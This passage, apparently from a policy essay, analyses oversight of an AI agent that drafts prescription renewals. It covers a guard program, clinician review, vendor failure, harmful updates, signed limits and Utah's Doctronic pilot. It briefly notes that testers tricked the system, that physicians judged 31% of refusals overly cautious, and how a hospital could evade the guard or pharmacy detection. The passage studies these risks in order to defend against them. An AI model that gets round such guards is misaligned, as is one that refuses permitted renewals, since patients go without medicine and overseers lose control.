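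Physicians thought 31% of Doctronic's refusals were overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the hospital's agent avoided those refusals but no others, 77 requests a day would still need nearly four hours. The agent might do better because it has the full record, but two hours could easily be too little.

The design therefore needs a rule for busy days. Requests beyond the 40 should wait for a clinician, and patients about to run out should get a few days' supply in the meantime. Otherwise a manager with a long queue will be tempted to let the agent approve the rest.

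### If the vendor lets the hospital down

If the vendor stops supporting the agent, the guard, the ranking and the clinicians' review keep working, because the hospital runs all of them. Keeping the two programs up to date costs the hospital $20,000 a year. But the vendor's monitoring and repairs end, and if the vendor also switches the model off, the agent can no longer draft renewals. Handling 400 requests by hand at two minutes each would take 13 hours and 20 minutes a day, and the hospital has only two hours.

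An escrow copy or a fixed version of the model would help only if somebody could still run it. The guard offers a simpler stopgap. It is an ordinary program, so it could issue one 30-day supply to each low-risk patient without any AI, provided the hospital's doctors had approved this in advance and the law allowed it. That would give the hospital about a month to hire staff or find another vendor. After that, the same patients would need renewals again, in addition to each day's new requests.

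Either Utah or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time. The termination clause has no notice period and makes no arrangements for patients. Patients can usually go back to their own doctors, but those doctors may have little time if many return at once.

The hospital should rehearse this once a year by switching the agent off for a working day without warning the reviewers. That evening, it would count the unfinished requests and the patients with three days of medicine or less. Covering the missing 11 hours and 20 minutes would cost about $1,100. A single day can't show how a backlog grows, so one clinic should occasionally work without the agent for a week. If patients would have run out of medicine, the hospital needs more staff or a better stopgap.

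A harmful update is harder to catch than a vendor's disappearance. Suppose a new version overlooks patients who say they stopped taking a medicine because it made them dizzy. The drug and dose haven't changed, so the guard lets the renewal through. Clinicians would probably spot the problem in the 40 cases they read, but it would also affect some of the 360 that nobody reads.

If the fault affects 2% of the 360, about seven patients a day get a medicine they should have stopped. A clinician who checks ten of the 360 at random has an 18% chance each day of finding a case. Finding the first case takes five and a half working days on average, by which time about 40 patients have been affected. The ten checks take half an hour a day and cost $12,500 a year.

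For the same money, the hospital can give the new version only a tenth of those requests at first and take all ten checks from that tenth. It would find the fault just as quickly, but after about four patients instead of 40. However, the vendor would have to run two versions at once, and a genuine repair would take longer to reach most patients.

### If the hospital wants looser limits

If the hospital wants the agent to renew another group of drugs, the guard's limits have to change. The guard accepts new limits only if an independent body and either firm have digitally signed them. This form of split control protects best when the firms cooperate. Changes to the ranking program should need the same two signatures, or the hospital could redefine which patients count as risky.

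Clinician review has no such protection. The hospital can leave every limit in place and, without anyone's signature, tell its staff to spend one minute on each case instead of three. The independent body should therefore plant wrong drafts among the 40 and renew the agent's 30-day licence only if the clinicians catch most of them.

Sometimes the hospital will be right to want a change. A workable rule would let any party take a drug off the agent's list the same day, as long as affected patients could get a clinician or a short supply. After its pilot began, Utah removed butalbital, a sedative that some headache pills contain, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Loosening a limit would take longer:

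1. The hospital writes down the change, the patients it affects, and the result that would make it withdraw the change.
2. The agent drafts renewals under the new limit, but clinicians decide every case until they have checked 1,620 drafts without finding a harmful one.
3. The independent body approves or refuses within 20 working days and publishes its reasons.
4. One clinic uses the new limit for three months, and the guard restores the old one automatically if random checks find too many mistakes.

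For a group of drugs with 20 requests a day, the first three steps take about 100 working days. If the change was safe, clinicians will have spent an hour a day on unnecessary checks, at a total cost of about $10,000. That is reasonable for adding a blood thinner to the list but seems excessive for a skin cream, so the body could accept fewer checks where a mistake does little harm. August AI, another company in Utah's programme, will start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

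Utah also requires two state bodies to sign each agreement and approve the company's benchmarks. If the company misses a benchmark, the pilot can't move on to lighter review. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe, so the state will probably have to judge requests of this kind.

### If both parties want looser limits

When the vendor and hospital agree, they can amend their contract, and the vendor has no reason to report what its monitoring shows. The guard then works only as long as the independent body has to sign and the vendor and hospital can't replace that body.

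Utah's experience shows how hard it is to find the right body. Its AI office is meant to foster innovation as well as protect the public. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which has the clinical knowledge, complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board called for an immediate suspension and the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

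That was a reasonable defence of the pilot's first phase, but the people best able to judge the risk still had no veto over the later phases. The state has since formed a working group with the board. In another pilot, which prescribes acne creams, a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

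Suppose the hospital pays $30,000 a year towards an independent body that has clinical knowledge and a veto. The two programs, the random checks and a one-day rehearsal bring the total cost of the added protection to about $63,600 a year. If the guard's refusals fit within the 40 daily reviews, the hospital keeps about $11,400 of the $75,000 it saved on staff.

But letting clinicians skim left the hospital $15,000 ahead, which is $3,600 a year more than it would gain from the redesign. It would therefore still choose skimming, even though the redesign prevents $200,000 of harm. Raising the hospital's share of the losses from 30% to 32% would change that, and so would sharing the independent body's costs with other hospitals. However, if the guard refused 112 requests a day, the extra reviews would cost another $90,000 a year, and the redesign would cost more than the staffing cut saved.

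### Assurance cases and pre-agreed changes

Safety engineers already use a method close to the four questions, called an assurance case. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim and a list of the assumptions behind it. England's health service requires one version from the maker of clinical software and another from the organisation that deploys it.

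In its safety case, the hospital might claim that fewer than one harmful renewal a day gets through, assuming clinicians spend 45 seconds on each request. When the hospital cuts staff, anyone who rereads the case can see that it no longer holds. But people may write a safety case and never test it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case contained serious errors and that those involved widely believed the plane was safe anyway.

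An assurance case can state an assumption about somebody's behaviour without identifying who would profit from breaking it. The four questions add that check. They are also a reason to attach a measurement and a consequence to each assumption. For example, if the typical review in the redesigned system fell below two minutes, the agent's licence would not renew until the hospital had restored the review time.

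Medical device regulators have a procedure similar to the rule for changing limits. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If it follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act similarly doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the vendor planned and documented in the first one.

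Such a plan is useful against harmful updates because the vendor has to choose its tests before it knows whether the new version will pass them. But it covers only changes to the product. It doesn't stop a vendor from ending support, and it doesn't apply when a hospital cuts review from 45 seconds to 18, because the software hasn't changed. The hospital's staffing therefore needs a separate plan, with a minimum review time that the hospital can't lower alone.

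It is also unclear whether the FDA will apply its rules to agents like this. According to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

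### What the example leaves out

The results depend heavily on catch rates that a real hospital would have to measure. If clinicians caught only 70% of the mistakes in three minutes, instead of 90%, the ranking would have to find six in seven of the harmful drafts that got past the guard.

Prescription renewals are also unusually easy to guard, because the program can check each one against an exact standard, the last prescription. The example also assumes honest patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, though the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

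The design's most serious omission is that it doesn't protect against a hospital determined to remove the limits. The hospital owns the computer that runs the guard, so it could install a version that approves everything. Outside pharmacies could refuse any AI renewal that the genuine guard hadn't signed with a key the hospital couldn't copy. But the hospital could then run an open-weight model and have a doctor sign its renewals in bulk, and these would look like ordinary prescriptions to a pharmacist. Tamper-proof hardware wouldn't prevent this if the hospital could run the model on another machine.

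Outsiders might still notice the pattern. A pharmacy network could see that one doctor had signed 400 renewals in ten minutes and report it to the licensing board. A hospital that knew about this check could spread the signatures over a full day and among several doctors. The board would then probably need a staff member to report the practice.
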